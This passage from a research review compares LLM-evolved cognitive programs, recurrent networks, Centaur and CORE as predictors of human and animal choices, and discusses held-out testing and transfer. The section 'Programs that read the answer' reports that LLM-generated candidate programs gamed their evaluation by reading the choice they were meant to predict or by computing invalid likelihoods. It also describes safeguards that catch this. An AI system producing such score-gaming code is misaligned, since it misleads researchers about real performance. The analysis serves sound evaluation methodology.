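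On the other datasets, the RNN led the handcrafted model by little or not at all, so the programs needed a much smaller improvement over the handcrafted model to match it. The paper's headline figure, a 4.1-point lead for the programs over handcrafted models, obscures this difference between datasets. The five gains in the table average 1.7 points, so the 4.1 is probably an average over subjects, most of whom were human.

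### How strong were the networks?

Matching an RNN is informative only if the RNN predicts well. On the monkey data, the RNN did worse than even the handcrafted model, which Kasenberg and colleagues attribute to the small dataset. The best monkey network had just two hidden units. The programs' largest advantage over the RNN was on this dataset, so it doesn't show how close they came to the best achievable prediction.

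The researchers tuned their networks by trying three learning rates, eight sizes from 1 to 128 hidden units, and three random starting points. They trained each network for 100,000 steps, checked its score every 100 steps and kept the best stopping point. For flies and both groups of rats, the best networks had the largest size and the fastest learning rate, and their scores peaked after only 100 or 200 steps. Because these settings were at the edge of the range tested, better ones may lie outside it. The early peaks suggest that the networks began to overfit almost at once, which stronger penalties on large weights might have prevented. The programs beat the networks by less than 0.2 points on flies and two-stage rats, so a modest improvement in the networks could reverse those results.

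The human network, by contrast, may still have been improving when training stopped, since its best stopping point was step 99,800, almost the end. Kasenberg and colleagues also trained each human network on only half of the sessions from half of the people, roughly 155,000 choices. Eckstein and colleagues trained their RNN on about three times as many choices from the same task. RNNs' lead over handcrafted models grows with the amount of data, so a network trained for longer on more data would probably have beaten the programs by more than 0.9 points.

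The programs also had a handicap, because their parameters were fitted separately to each person. Each person made about 717 choices, and each fit used about half of them, 358. Estimating $k$ parameters from $n$ choices adds, on average, about $k/2n$ nats per choice to the loss on new data. For a program with ten parameters that is 0.014 nats, about the size of the remaining gap. The code may therefore be as good as the network's learned rule, and the shortfall may come from estimating each person's parameters from so few choices. A program with one set of parameters for everyone would avoid this loss but miss the differences between people.

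According to Katahira, a handcrafted model that is fitted to each individual and still predicts worse than a pooled RNN probably lacks a mechanism, unless the records are short. In the human comparison the programs predict worse than the RNN, but the records are short, so the result cannot settle whether the programs lack a mechanism.

The fly comparison is the most even because each fly did a single session, so both the programs and the networks had one set of parameters for all flies. By Katahira's reasoning, a tie under these conditions makes a much better model unlikely, provided the network learned the true process. The fly network's odd tuning result is a reason to doubt that it did.

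### What a shorter program costs

The programs that match the networks are long, averaging 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the handcrafted models, and the programs that people can easily read predict less well. On all five datasets, the fit fell as DataDIVER let simplified programs keep a smaller share of the gain over the handcrafted model.

The last three columns of the next table estimate how much of the RNN's lead over the handcrafted model would remain at each level. These estimates are the floor multiplied by the gains reported above, so they are approximate minimums, not scores that Kasenberg and colleagues measured.

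| Level | Effort, relative to best-fitting program | How readable the researchers found it | Humans | Two-stage rats | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 100% | Long, redundant, not readily interpretable | 87% | 114% | 138% |
| 90% floor | 30% | Often not fully understandable, but a source of testable ideas | 78% | 102% | 124% |
| 75% floor | 14% | Fully understandable with moderate effort | 65% | 85% | 103% |
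| 50% floor | 10% | Readily understandable | 43% | 57% | 69% |

On the human data, a program that a specialist can understand without much work keeps less than half of the RNN's advantage. Moving from the 50% floor to the 75% floor seems worthwhile, because it takes about two-fifths more effort and increases the share of the advantage kept by half. Moving from the 75% floor to the 90% floor doubles the effort and adds about 13 percentage points on the human data. Getting the last tenth of the gain then more than triples the effort.

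On flies, a program at the 75% floor would already tie with the network, so the researchers could match it with a program they fully understand. On monkeys, even the handcrafted model beats the network. Whether a readable program can match a network therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the network was, which depends on the amount of data and how well the researchers trained the network.

Simplified programs usually still predicted better than the handcrafted model. Of 58 evolved programs, 54 predicted significantly better than the handcrafted model for their dataset, including all 15 best-fitting programs and 39 of the 43 simplified ones. Three floors for each of three runs on five datasets should have produced 45 simplified programs, but the first stage sometimes failed to produce a program that reached the 90% floor, which DataDIVER sets from the best of its three runs. A single run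 of the search may therefore not find programs that predict as well as those from another run.

The programs at the 50% floor predict better than the handcrafted models, although they have only 59% of the effort on average. For the monkeys and the two-stage rats, changing what the model remembers improved accuracy more than extra lines of code would have. The handcrafted monkey model adds a bonus to the value of a new image, and the bonus fades at the same rate as the monkey learns about rewards. This underestimates how strongly monkeys prefer a new image at first. Eight of the nine simplified programs instead keep a separate record of novelty, which can fade at its own speed. For the two-stage rats, the handcrafted model stores a single number for the preference between the two options, while all nine programs store a value for each, so the value of the unchosen option can fade while that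 of the chosen one is updated.

Kasenberg and colleagues found the readable programs more useful than the best-fitting ones. Wang and colleagues likewise chose to study the simplest of the programs that fit rock-paper-scissors play well.

### Programs that read the answer

Testing on held-out data does not detect a program that uses the choice it is supposed to predict. GeCCo's functions receive all of a person's choices and compute the likelihood themselves, so their format does not prevent this. The DisCo study describes a program from its own search that computes the values of the two options, then adds a bonus to whichever option the person is about to choose before applying the softmax rule. If the two values are equal, the bonus is 1 and $\beta$ is 5, the program gives the actual choice a probability of 0.993. It will do equally well on new people, because it receives their choices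 too.

The DisCo researchers ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, generating 200 candidate programs per run, and between 69 and 149 of the 1,000 candidates per task used the choice they were predicting. Others drew random numbers while computing probabilities, so the same data gave a different score each time. Some computed the likelihood wrongly, for instance from probabilities that did not add up to one. GeCCo's final program was invalid in two of the five runs on every task. The code excerpts that Rmus and colleagues print from their best programs show no sign of these faults.

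DisCo's fixed evaluation code computes the likelihood. Before any fitting, an automatic check changes later observations at random and confirms that earlier predictions stay the same. With its safeguards on, DisCo's searches from standard models of the two-stage task ended with BICs between 216 and 225, compared with 277 for guessing. One search with the safeguards off ended at 37. A valid model of noisy human choices is unlikely to score that far below the others.

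DataDIVER's template prevents the most direct form of cheating, which is reading the choice to be predicted from the input. Its functions receive only the latest choice and reward and must return probabilities for the next choice.

### How repeated selection spoils a test

Picking the best of many programs can also overstate its accuracy, even when every program is valid. If a search scores 100,000 programs that truly predict equally well, their measured scores will still differ by luck, and the best of 100,000 independent scores will be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. In the earlier example, a choice has a true probability of 0.8, and one model gives 0.8 while the other gives 0.7. Over 10,000 choices, the measured difference between those models has a standard deviation of about 0.0022 nats per choice. With that standard deviation, the winner of the search would look about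 0.01 nats per choice better than it is, or a little over half a percentage point of normalized likelihood at a score of 0.6.

That is as large as the programs' entire gain over the handcrafted model on flies, monkeys or the two-port rats. With a million choices it would be ten times smaller. Programs in a real search also resemble one another, so much of the chance variation in their scores is shared, and the effect is weaker than it would be for independent scores.

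An evolutionary search can also accumulate lucky gains, because it builds new programs from the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 50 small edits do nothing useful, but each changes the measured score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001. Keeping only the luckiest edit raises the measured score by about 0.002. Keeping every edit that seems to help raises it by about 0.02 and makes the program longer.

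Fitting a program's parameters on some sessions and scoring it on others does not stop the search from favouring programs that score well by luck. DataDIVER scores each edited program on the held-out sessions and uses the score to decide which programs to keep, so those sessions act as training data for the code. Kasenberg and colleagues also split the subjects. They ran the search only on the even-numbered people and animals and computed the reported scores on the odd-numbered ones, so any luck accumulated during the search does not carry over. They similarly chose the networks' size, learning rate and stopping point on the even-numbered subjects. For the final scores, they refitted the programs' parameters from new random starting points, so a program could not benefit from a lucky start during the search.

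GeCCo is protected in the same way, because the participants in its final comparison are not used in the search. It also tries 30 candidates per run, so it has much less opportunity than a search of 100,000 steps to select a program that scores well by chance.

The clearest gap in DataDIVER's protection concerns the hand-assembled "synthesis" programs. The deletion tests that guided their assembly used the odd-numbered subjects, so the programs' scores on those subjects are no longer a clean test. The effect is probably small, because the researchers made a few dozen decisions, not thousands, but the 54 programs that beat the handcrafted models are better evidence.

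Repeated use of the held-out subjects by the same group is harder to measure. Kasenberg and colleagues took their rule for splitting subjects from the earlier CogFunSearch work, which also covered humans, rats and flies. Where the data are the same, the group already knew how well one generation of programs did on the odd-numbered subjects when it designed the next. Even without deliberate tuning, those subjects have influenced the choice of design if designs that score well on them are more likely to be used in the next paper.

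Information about the held-out animals can also reach the programs through the language model. DataDIVER's prompts sometimes ask it to add an idea from the literature, which includes papers on these same datasets. If a researcher discovered a habit by studying all the rats in an experiment, the published finding reflects the held-out rats too. The handcrafted models benefit more directly, because their designers usually worked with all the animals. Splitting the subjects cannot remove this information, but testing the finished programs on animals from a new experiment would avoid the problem.

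## Do the comparisons hold across many experiments and in new ones?

Most of the comparisons so far used one or a few experiments, and researchers tested each model on choices from the same experiments they had fitted it to. A result from one bandit task may not hold for memory tests or moral judgements. A model that predicts new people well may still fail when the payoffs, the instructions or the population change. Since 2025, large collections of psychology experiments written out as text have let researchers study both problems.

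### Centaur against specialised models

Centaur appeared in *Nature* in July 2025. Its developers left the weights of Llama-3.1-70B unchanged and added small trainable matrices, which increase the number of parameters by 0.15%. They trained these matrices on the 160 experiments, a dataset they call Psych-101. Only people's responses counted towards the training loss. In each experiment, the developers trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%.

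*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports an average NLL of 0.44 per response for Centaur on those held-out people, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. The corresponding normalized likelihoods are 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

But many of the specialised models were weak. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* lists 14 of them. For six tasks, mostly tests of memory and attention, the model is a table of how often people press each key when a given key is correct. For judgements of grammar, it is a fixed set of probabilities for each trial number. Seven bandit and gambling tasks use the same version of Q-learning without forgetting, although Eckstein and colleagues included forgetting in their best handcrafted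 model.

Each specialised model also had one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur receives everything a person has done so far in the session and can adapt to them. Katahira's simulations showed that a correct model with common parameters can predict worse than a network for this reason alone. Centaur's developers acknowledge in the supplement that it has to make inferences about the person who produced the choices in order to predict well.

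Centaur's developers also estimated a noise ceiling for choices13k, the large risky-choice dataset, and for an experiment on delayed rewards. Centaur scored well above it, which is possible because the ceiling treats each question separately, while Centaur can use a person's earlier answers to predict the next one. When the developers gave Centaur one question at a time, it only matched the specialised models, at about half of the estimated ceiling. Its lead on these two experiments therefore seems to come from using each person's earlier answers rather than from a better account of gambles or delays. However, isolated questions were unlike the long transcripts Centaur was trained on, which may have lowered its score.

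The developers then tested the models on experiments that were not in the training data. They gave the specialised models parameters fitted to the most similar training experiment. The table shows the average NLL per response.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage task with a new cover story about magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
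| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted behaviour better than Llama in all six further experiments, which covered moral dilemmas, economic games and other tasks. The difference was significant in five.

### Does Centaur use the task?

Critics suspected that Centaur mostly continues patterns in a person's key presses. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed either the task description or the choice history from its input. Centaur still beat the specialised models on some tasks without the task description, but did worse than those models on others without the choice history.

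Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to press J every time, or kept only the choices. With missing or misleading instructions, Centaur still predicted better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand the instructions. In every comparison, though, it predicted significantly better with the complete transcript.

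The instruction to press J is an odd test for a model that predicts what people do. The transcript still shows someone pressing J on some trials and another key on others, so a good model would base its predictions on those choices rather than on the instruction. Deleting the instructions is also a mild change when each line still describes, for example, a tree, the garden it might grow in and the points the person won.

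A broader test comes from *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, in which Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet trained their smaller language models in the same way as Centaur. They removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{complete}}}$$

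Here $k$ is the number of response options, so $\ln k$ is the NLL of guessing. If a model's NLL on a two-option task is 0.45 with the complete transcript and 0.49 without the instructions, then $R$ is 0.203/0.243, or 84%.

| Transcript | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Complete | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

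The instructions matter little, as Liu and Ding found, but the models did worse than guessing without the content of the stimuli and feedback. Xie and Zhu's result for choice histories held on the two sequential tasks they used, but not on average. Shortcuts therefore explain Centaur's performance on some tasks, but probably not on most.

A score below chance means the models made confident wrong predictions on text unlike anything in their training. The test therefore measures both how much information the missing words carried and how badly the altered text disrupts these particular models. Training a separate model on choice histories alone would give a better estimate of what the histories can predict.

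Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the trained models' predictions in an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects and the order of the triplets carries no information. Shuffling did change the predictions in an experiment on delayed rewards, where each offer depends on the person's previous answer. A model that uses the structure of the task should produce both results.

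### Other objections to Centaur

A model that predicts people's choices well from their past choices may not produce similar choices on its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play three tasks by itself. In one, option 1 paid off 80% of the time and option 2 paid off 20%, and these rates swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted a simulated Q-learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played the task itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing option 1 to the end.

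A second task gives people either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People explore more when they have six, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's own choices lacked this effect. Centaur's developers had reported a better match on the same task, with average rewards of 54.1 points for Centaur and 52.8 for people, and a similar level of exploration. Centaur's success on such a test seems to depend on which statistic the researchers check. In the third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and have to notice when it changes. This task was not in Centaur's training set, and a specialised model predicted and imitated people's choices better than Centaur did.

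In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that nobody severely tested Centaur on the effects that matter to psychological theory, and that it behaves implausibly under simple manipulations because it has none of the basic limits of human cognition. Their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could be fitted to behaviour from any source. Better scores would not resolve these objections, because they concern explanation.

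In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to match Centaur without any fine-tuning. They gave five general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, documents describing the reward scheme of the two-stage task. The models' negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) were between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with Centaur's published 0.51 on the magic-carpet version. The researchers concluded that a fit close to Centaur's is not evidence of human-like processing.

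The comparison is weak for two reasons. The researchers couldn't get probabilities from all the models, so they had each one make the same decision 150 times with its randomness setting at zero, and counted how often its choice matched the person's. At that setting a model mostly repeats its most likely answer, so the counts are poor estimates of its probabilities. The documents also contained information about the reward on the current trial, which a person learns only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information for two of the models, the NLLs rose to 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than guessing between two options (0.693). The near-match with Centaur therefore probably depended on information the participants didn't have when they chose.

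LAPITHS also rates how closely a model resembles human cognition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Centaur scored 0.96 for matching people's behaviour on the two-stage task but 0.17 for its structure, and 0.42 overall. Its structure was marked down partly because its weights stay fixed during the task. That is a strange objection, because a Q-learner's parameters stay fixed too. A Q-learner learns by updating its values, and the text that Centaur has processed so far could play the same role.

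Centaur's developers do not appear to have replied to these critics directly, but some of their later work is relevant to the dispute. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur still predicted people better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports the claim that Centaur generalises to new tasks, but does not explain how it does so.

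Most language models that people use have had further training to make them good assistants. Binz and colleagues found that this training made models slightly worse at predicting people, by 0.11 standard deviations for training in following instructions and 0.14 for training in reasoning. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers made almost no difference, so Centaur's advantage from tracking individuals probably comes from the participants' earlier choices.

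Researchers have also begun to use Centaur in place of participants. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), language-model agents built theories from 50 experiments with 25 simulated participants each, and the researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments that the agents had not used. The paper reports that such theories can generalise to people. This use requires Centaur's own choices to resemble people's, so the failures that Namazova and colleagues found matter more here than its NLL.

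### CORE: one memory model for 137 experiments

A year after Centaur, Binz and Schulz built CORE (COntextual Retrieval and Encoding), a model based on established psychological principles that has about 150,000 times fewer parameters. It converts the transcript of a session into phonemes, the units of sound in speech, and represents each phoneme as a list of 128 learned numbers. These lists pass through six memory layers in sequence, and each layer adds its output to its input. A softmax then turns the last layer's output into a probability for each response button.

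Each layer stores associations in a matrix $H$. For every phoneme, it computes four things from its current input $x_t$: a key $k_t$, under which to store something, a query $q_t$, with which to look something up, a list of forgetting factors $\alpha_t$ and a list of learning rates $\beta_t$. The factors and rates all lie between 0 and 1. The layer then does the following:

$$v_t = x_t - H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t)\,k_t$$

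$$H_t = H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t) + \mathrm{diag}(\beta_t)\,v_t\,k_t^{\top}$$

$$y_t = H_t\,q_t$$

The first equation computes a prediction error by subtracting what the faded memory predicts for this key from the actual input. The second fades the old memory and stores the error under the key, scaled by the learning rates. ($\mathrm{diag}$ means each feature has its own factor.) The third retrieves whatever is stored under keys that resemble the query.

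With a single feature, these equations reduce to the Q-learning update. Suppose the memory, after fading, returns 0.5 for a key, the input is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.4. The prediction error is 0.3, and looking up the same key now returns 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the memory holds nothing else, a query with a similarity of 0.5 to the key returns half as much, 0.31. Unlike Q-learning, CORE stores many such values at once, spreads them across similar keys, and computes new learning rates and forgetting factors at every step.

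Binz and Schulz fitted one set of parameters to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201. They held out up to 100 sessions per study, 597,873 choices in all. They then removed or replaced one component at a time and refitted the model. They also trained a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with the same number of layers and the same width. The per-choice figures below are the totals divided by the number of choices.

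| Model | Held-out NLL | Per choice |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.439 |
| CORE storing raw inputs, not prediction errors | 266,995 | 0.447 |
| CORE reading word fragments, not phonemes | 269,586 | 0.451 |
| CORE without forgetting | 276,055 | 0.462 |
| Transformer | 329,043 | 0.550 |
| CORE with one layer | 361,488 | 0.605 |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.651 |

Binz and Schulz report that CORE beat the Transformer in all 62 studies and Centaur in 47.

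The comparison with Centaur is hard to interpret because Binz and Schulz do not say in their methods whether they retrained Centaur or how they prompted it. They had language models transcribe the experiments again, with new markers around people's responses. If they used the published version of Centaur, it had been trained on a different set of experiments in another format, while CORE had been trained on all 137. The table suggests a problem of this kind. CORE with one layer has a lower NLL than Centaur, although Binz and Schulz say that it can only recognise familiar tokens and can't learn how choices lead to outcomes. It seems unlikely that such a model really predicts people better than Centaur, which beat Q-learning and similar models on its own test.

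The Transformer was given the same choices, so it is a fairer comparison. Its input was word fragments, but this explains little of its deficit, since CORE did only 0.012 per choice worse with the same kind of input. However, the Transformer was tiny by current standards, and Binz and Schulz report no search for its best settings. The most informative black box would have been a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the same 137 experiments. Oh and Gobet found that fine-tuning on Psych-101 improved the NLL by 0.19 on average, and that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on held-out people if its extra matrices were large enough, so this comparison would not need a large model.

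The ablations also weaken the claim that psychological principles explain the result. Stacking six layers improved prediction by 0.165 per choice, far more than any other component, but nearly all modern neural networks stack layers. Prediction errors, one of the oldest ideas in learning theory, improved it by 0.007.

### Which effects CORE reproduces

Binz and Schulz also had CORE generate its own choices, with as many simulated participants as the original study had, up to 1,000. Language-model agents wrote a simulator for each experiment and a script to test its main effects. The researchers kept only the effects that the script also found in the original human data, which left 67 effects from 47 experiments. CORE reproduced 50 of them. An effect counted as reproduced if it was significant in the reported direction, or if it was not significant and the study had predicted no effect.

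| Area | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Reward learning | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choice and delayed rewards | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 |

CORE did worst where people rely on knowledge from outside the laboratory, which it can't acquire. For instance, it didn't show the framing effect in moral dilemmas, where people's answers depend on the wording. It also didn't show the benefit people get from practising one sorting rule at a time instead of mixing two. In six other cases its effect was in the right direction but not significant, and some of those effects are fragile in people too.

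Reproducing 50 of the 67 effects is harder than achieving a low NLL, because the model has to produce the effects without being given a person's choices. The one-layer version reproduced only 22 effects, and the version without forgetting reproduced 42, even though its NLL was just 5% higher than CORE's. The simulations therefore revealed a fault that looked minor when measured by NLL. But CORE had been trained on the experiments whose effects it reproduced, so the test doesn't show how well it would do in new experiments.

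### Is CORE interpretable?

CORE keeps too many numbers in memory for anyone to follow it by hand. Each of its six layers has four memory matrices of 32 by 32 numbers, so the model carries 24,576 numbers from one phoneme to the next. A Q-learner on the four-key task carries four, and the smallest networks of Ji-An and colleagues carry one.

CORE's parts have names from psychology, but each name refers to a kind of quantity, not a single number. A Q-learner's learning rate is one fitted number that a researcher can compare between patients and healthy people. CORE has 128 learning rates in every layer and uses a learned matrix to recompute all of them at each phoneme. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that they have no theory of how the model computes its keys, values, learning rates and forgetting factors.

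The equations also belong to machine learning as much as to psychology. Linear attention, a variant of the mechanism in Transformers that needs less computation, stores values under keys and retrieves them with queries in the same way. Gated Delta Networks, which Binz and Schulz cite as a source, are close to CORE's memory layer, and the forgetting factor would be called a gate in machine learning. CORE leaves out the other computations such networks normally contain, so everything it does has to pass through the memory. This design lets the ablations test what each ingredient contributes, but it doesn't explain any particular prediction.

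Binz and Schulz also looked for learning patterns known from psychology in the fitted model. Bayesian theories predict that people learn less from each new outcome as evidence accumulates. In one dimension of the fifth layer, the learning rate fell over the course of a game in 15 of 17 experiments. In another, memory became 80% shorter at the boundary between games, consistent with a reset. The researchers chose these two dimensions because they showed the largest consistent changes. Across all 128 dimensions of the layer, the learning rate fell in 89 and memory shortened at the boundary in 94, compared with 64 expected by chance. The patterns are probably real, but, as with the large RNNs, the researchers found them by probing a black box after fitting it.

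CORE is easier to interpret than Centaur, and Binz and Schulz present it as a step between classical models and black boxes. Its success is evidence that a model with little besides memory can predict many kinds of choice, but not that short programs can, because no one has shown that a short program can replace the learned matrices.

### When the experiment changes

Tests of Centaur on new experiments also show how well handcrafted models predict behaviour in new settings. Changing the cover story of the two-stage task made the specialised model's predictions only slightly worse. It scored 0.61 on the magic-carpet version with parameters from the older spaceship version. Da Pelo and colleagues report that the same type of model scores 0.588, about 0.02 better, when fitted to other people from the magic-carpet study.

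On the bandit with three options, the specialised model scored 0.98, and guessing would have scored 1.10. The poor score may come from a change in reward scale rather than from the model's equations. The softmax rule multiplies each option's value by a weight, and the right weight depends on the size of the rewards. With a weight of 0.1 per point, a lead of 10 points makes an option $e^{1}$, or 2.7, times as likely to be chosen as another. If the new experiment gives a tenth as many points, the lead shrinks to 1 point, the same weight makes the option only 1.1 times as likely, and the model's choices look almost random. Rescaling the rewards before transferring the parameters would avoid this.

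The black-box models that Oh and Gobet trained were almost tied on new people in familiar experiments but far apart in 18 new experiments. On new people, all 14 of their fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which has 14 billion parameters, but only three beat it in new experiments. For Qwen3 models, a tenfold increase in size improved the NLL by 0.014 in familiar experiments and by 0.104 in new ones. A tie between two models on held-out people is therefore weak evidence that they would tie in new experiments.

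A change of population can matter as much as a change of task. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared choices13k, which Peterson and colleagues collected online, with data from laboratory studies of similar gambles. The clearest difference was in problems where one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. Choices between such gambles were closer to 50:50 in choices13k than in the laboratory data.

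Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants chose more noisily. To test this, they added a model of decision noise to the predictions of a neural network trained on laboratory data. On choices13k, the combination outperformed every other model that hadn't been trained on that dataset. Much of what a network learns from one dataset may therefore be about how carefully the participants answered.

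Even a modest amount of guessing has a large effect on the scores. Suppose that 95% of attentive people pick the better gamble, and that 30% of an online sample guess. The observed proportion is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. A model that perfectly predicts the attentive population then has a squared error of 0.018 on this problem, more than the average error of 0.0113 that Peterson and colleagues' mixture model achieved on choices13k. Their model gives dominated gambles a fixed probability of being chosen, which would have to change with the population.

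In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) directly measured how well models fitted to some groups of people predict the answers of others. Their data came from 44 groups of subjects who had stated the guaranteed amount they considered as good as a lottery. They also derived a range that should contain the error in a new group with a chosen probability, provided that the old and new groups are random draws from the same larger set of groups. The economic models were expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory. The black boxes were random forests and kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the answers to similar lotteries.

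The black boxes predicted better when the researchers held out people from the same groups as the training data, but the economic models predicted better when the researchers held out whole groups with their own lotteries. This can happen, for example, because a random forest predicts averages of the answers in its training data. If no lottery there was worth more than 100 dollars, it can't predict a higher value for a lottery with a prize of 500 dollars. Expected utility theory can, because its formula still applies to the larger prize.

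A black-box model can also take a theory's prediction as an input. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. Their model, BEAST-GB, builds on a theory of risky choice called BEAST. According to BEAST, people compare the expected values of two gambles and also imagine a few possible outcomes of each, sometimes in a biased way, for example as if all the outcomes were equally likely. BEAST-GB gives the theory's prediction, along with other quantities suggested by behavioural research, to a gradient-boosting algorithm, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

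BEAST-GB won CPC18, an open competition to predict risky choices. On two larger datasets, it beat both dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. In experimental contexts it hadn't trained on, it predicted choices better than direct empirical generalisation, which uses how often people chose a gamble in one context as the forecast for the next.

BEAST-GB isn't a readable model, because nobody can follow hundreds of trees. Its success shows that a theory can provide information that applies across experiments and is hard for a flexible model to learn from the data alone. This fits the results of Andrews and colleagues, and it suggests that combining a theory with a flexible model can improve predictions in new experiments, even if the theory alone isn't the best predictor.

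A held-out score is thus most likely to carry over to a new experiment that changes only the wording and keeps similar people, payoffs and choices. It is least reliable for ranking a flexible model against a theory, because their ranking can reverse when the lotteries or the population change. Kasenberg and colleagues held out subjects and sessions in their program searches, but not experiments. Where their programs tied with RNNs, it is therefore unclear which would predict better on a bandit with different payoffs. The economic results give some reason to favour the programs, but only if their parameters keep their meaning when the scale of the rewards changes.

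## Does an equal score mean the same mechanism?

A normalized likelihood depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the choices people made, not on what the model stores or how it computes those probabilities. If a program and an RNN tie on new subjects, or even in new experiments, they probably give similar probabilities, but they may compute them in completely different ways.

### Two learners that make the same choices

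Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a left and a right key, and each press either wins or loses. A value learner keeps one number per key. After each press, the pressed key's value moves 60% of the way towards the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), and the other key's value moves 60% of the way towards zero. A memory learner stores only the last three trials and uses them to score each key before every choice, adding 0.6 if the key won on the last trial, 0.24 if it won two trials ago, and 0.096 if it won three trials ago.

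If the left key wins, loses and wins again, the value learner's estimate for it goes from 0 to 0.6, then 0.24, then 0.696. The memory learner adds 0.6 for the latest win and 0.096 for the first, which also gives 0.696. With the same softmax rule, both learners give the left key the same probability.

Writing out the value learner's updates shows why:

$$Q_t = (1-\alpha)^{t-1} Q_1 + \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{t-1} (1-\alpha)^{m-1} r_{t-m}$$

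Here $r_{t-m}$ is 1 if the key won $m$ trials ago and 0 otherwise. *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency* gives this derivation, which follows earlier work by Katahira. Once the first term has faded, this value learner is equivalent to a regression on past rewards. If the memory learner remembered every trial, no amount of choice data could distinguish it from the value learner.

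With a memory of three trials, the two models differ slightly, because the value learner keeps a trace of older wins. That trace is at most $0.4^3$, or 0.064, and with $\beta = 3$ it changes the choice probability by at most 5 percentage points. If half of the trials are wins, at random and equally often on each side, the wrong model scores only about 0.001 nats per choice worse than the right one. That difference would reach two standard errors after about 8,000 choices, but the average person on the four-key task made 717.

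The value learner and the memory learner are still different psychological theories, because only the memory learner can recall what happened two trials ago. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that different internal computations can produce similar outputs, so two systems that behave similarly can look more alike as explanations than they are. A large Rashomon set makes a good readable model likely to exist, but it may contain several readable models with different mechanisms.

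### What an average hides

Models can also have equal or nearly equal scores when their predictions differ a lot on a few trials. Suppose people repeat their last choice 90% of the time in a situation that makes up 2% of trials, and a model predicts 50%. On those trials the model's expected NLL is 0.693, and the best possible is 0.325. The difference of 0.368 raises the average NLL over all trials by only 0.007, which lowers a normalized likelihood of 0.600 to about 0.596.

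Several reported gaps between models are about this size. For example, the best-fitting programs of Kasenberg and colleagues beat the handcrafted models by about half a percentage point on flies, monkeys and two-port rats. A gap of that size could come from one strong habit that the weaker model lacks, or from many small errors. When the true probability is 0.5, a model that is off by 6 percentage points on every trial loses as much as one that lacks the 90% habit.

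A researcher who knows which situations to examine can easily tell these cases apart. Eckstein and colleagues collected 617,871 choices, so 2% is more than 12,000 trials, which is easily enough to distinguish 90% from 50%. Identifying those situations is harder, and the score doesn't help with that.

### How much a good fit proves

Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit alone is not enough to support a theory. Readers also need to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, and whether they were ever likely.

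Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe defended good fits as evidence, citing six lasting theories, including Kepler's. In the *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that a good fit is meaningful only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. They said the three examples from outside psychology met this standard, because everyone could see how each theory might have failed, but they found flaws in the three psychological examples.

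Testing a program on new subjects partly meets this demand, because a program that has only fitted the noise in its training data will fail there. But if people had behaved differently, 100,000 steps of rewriting would probably have produced a different program with an equally good score. The winning program's success is therefore weak evidence for the general ideas that the language model built into all its programs, such as learning from prediction errors.

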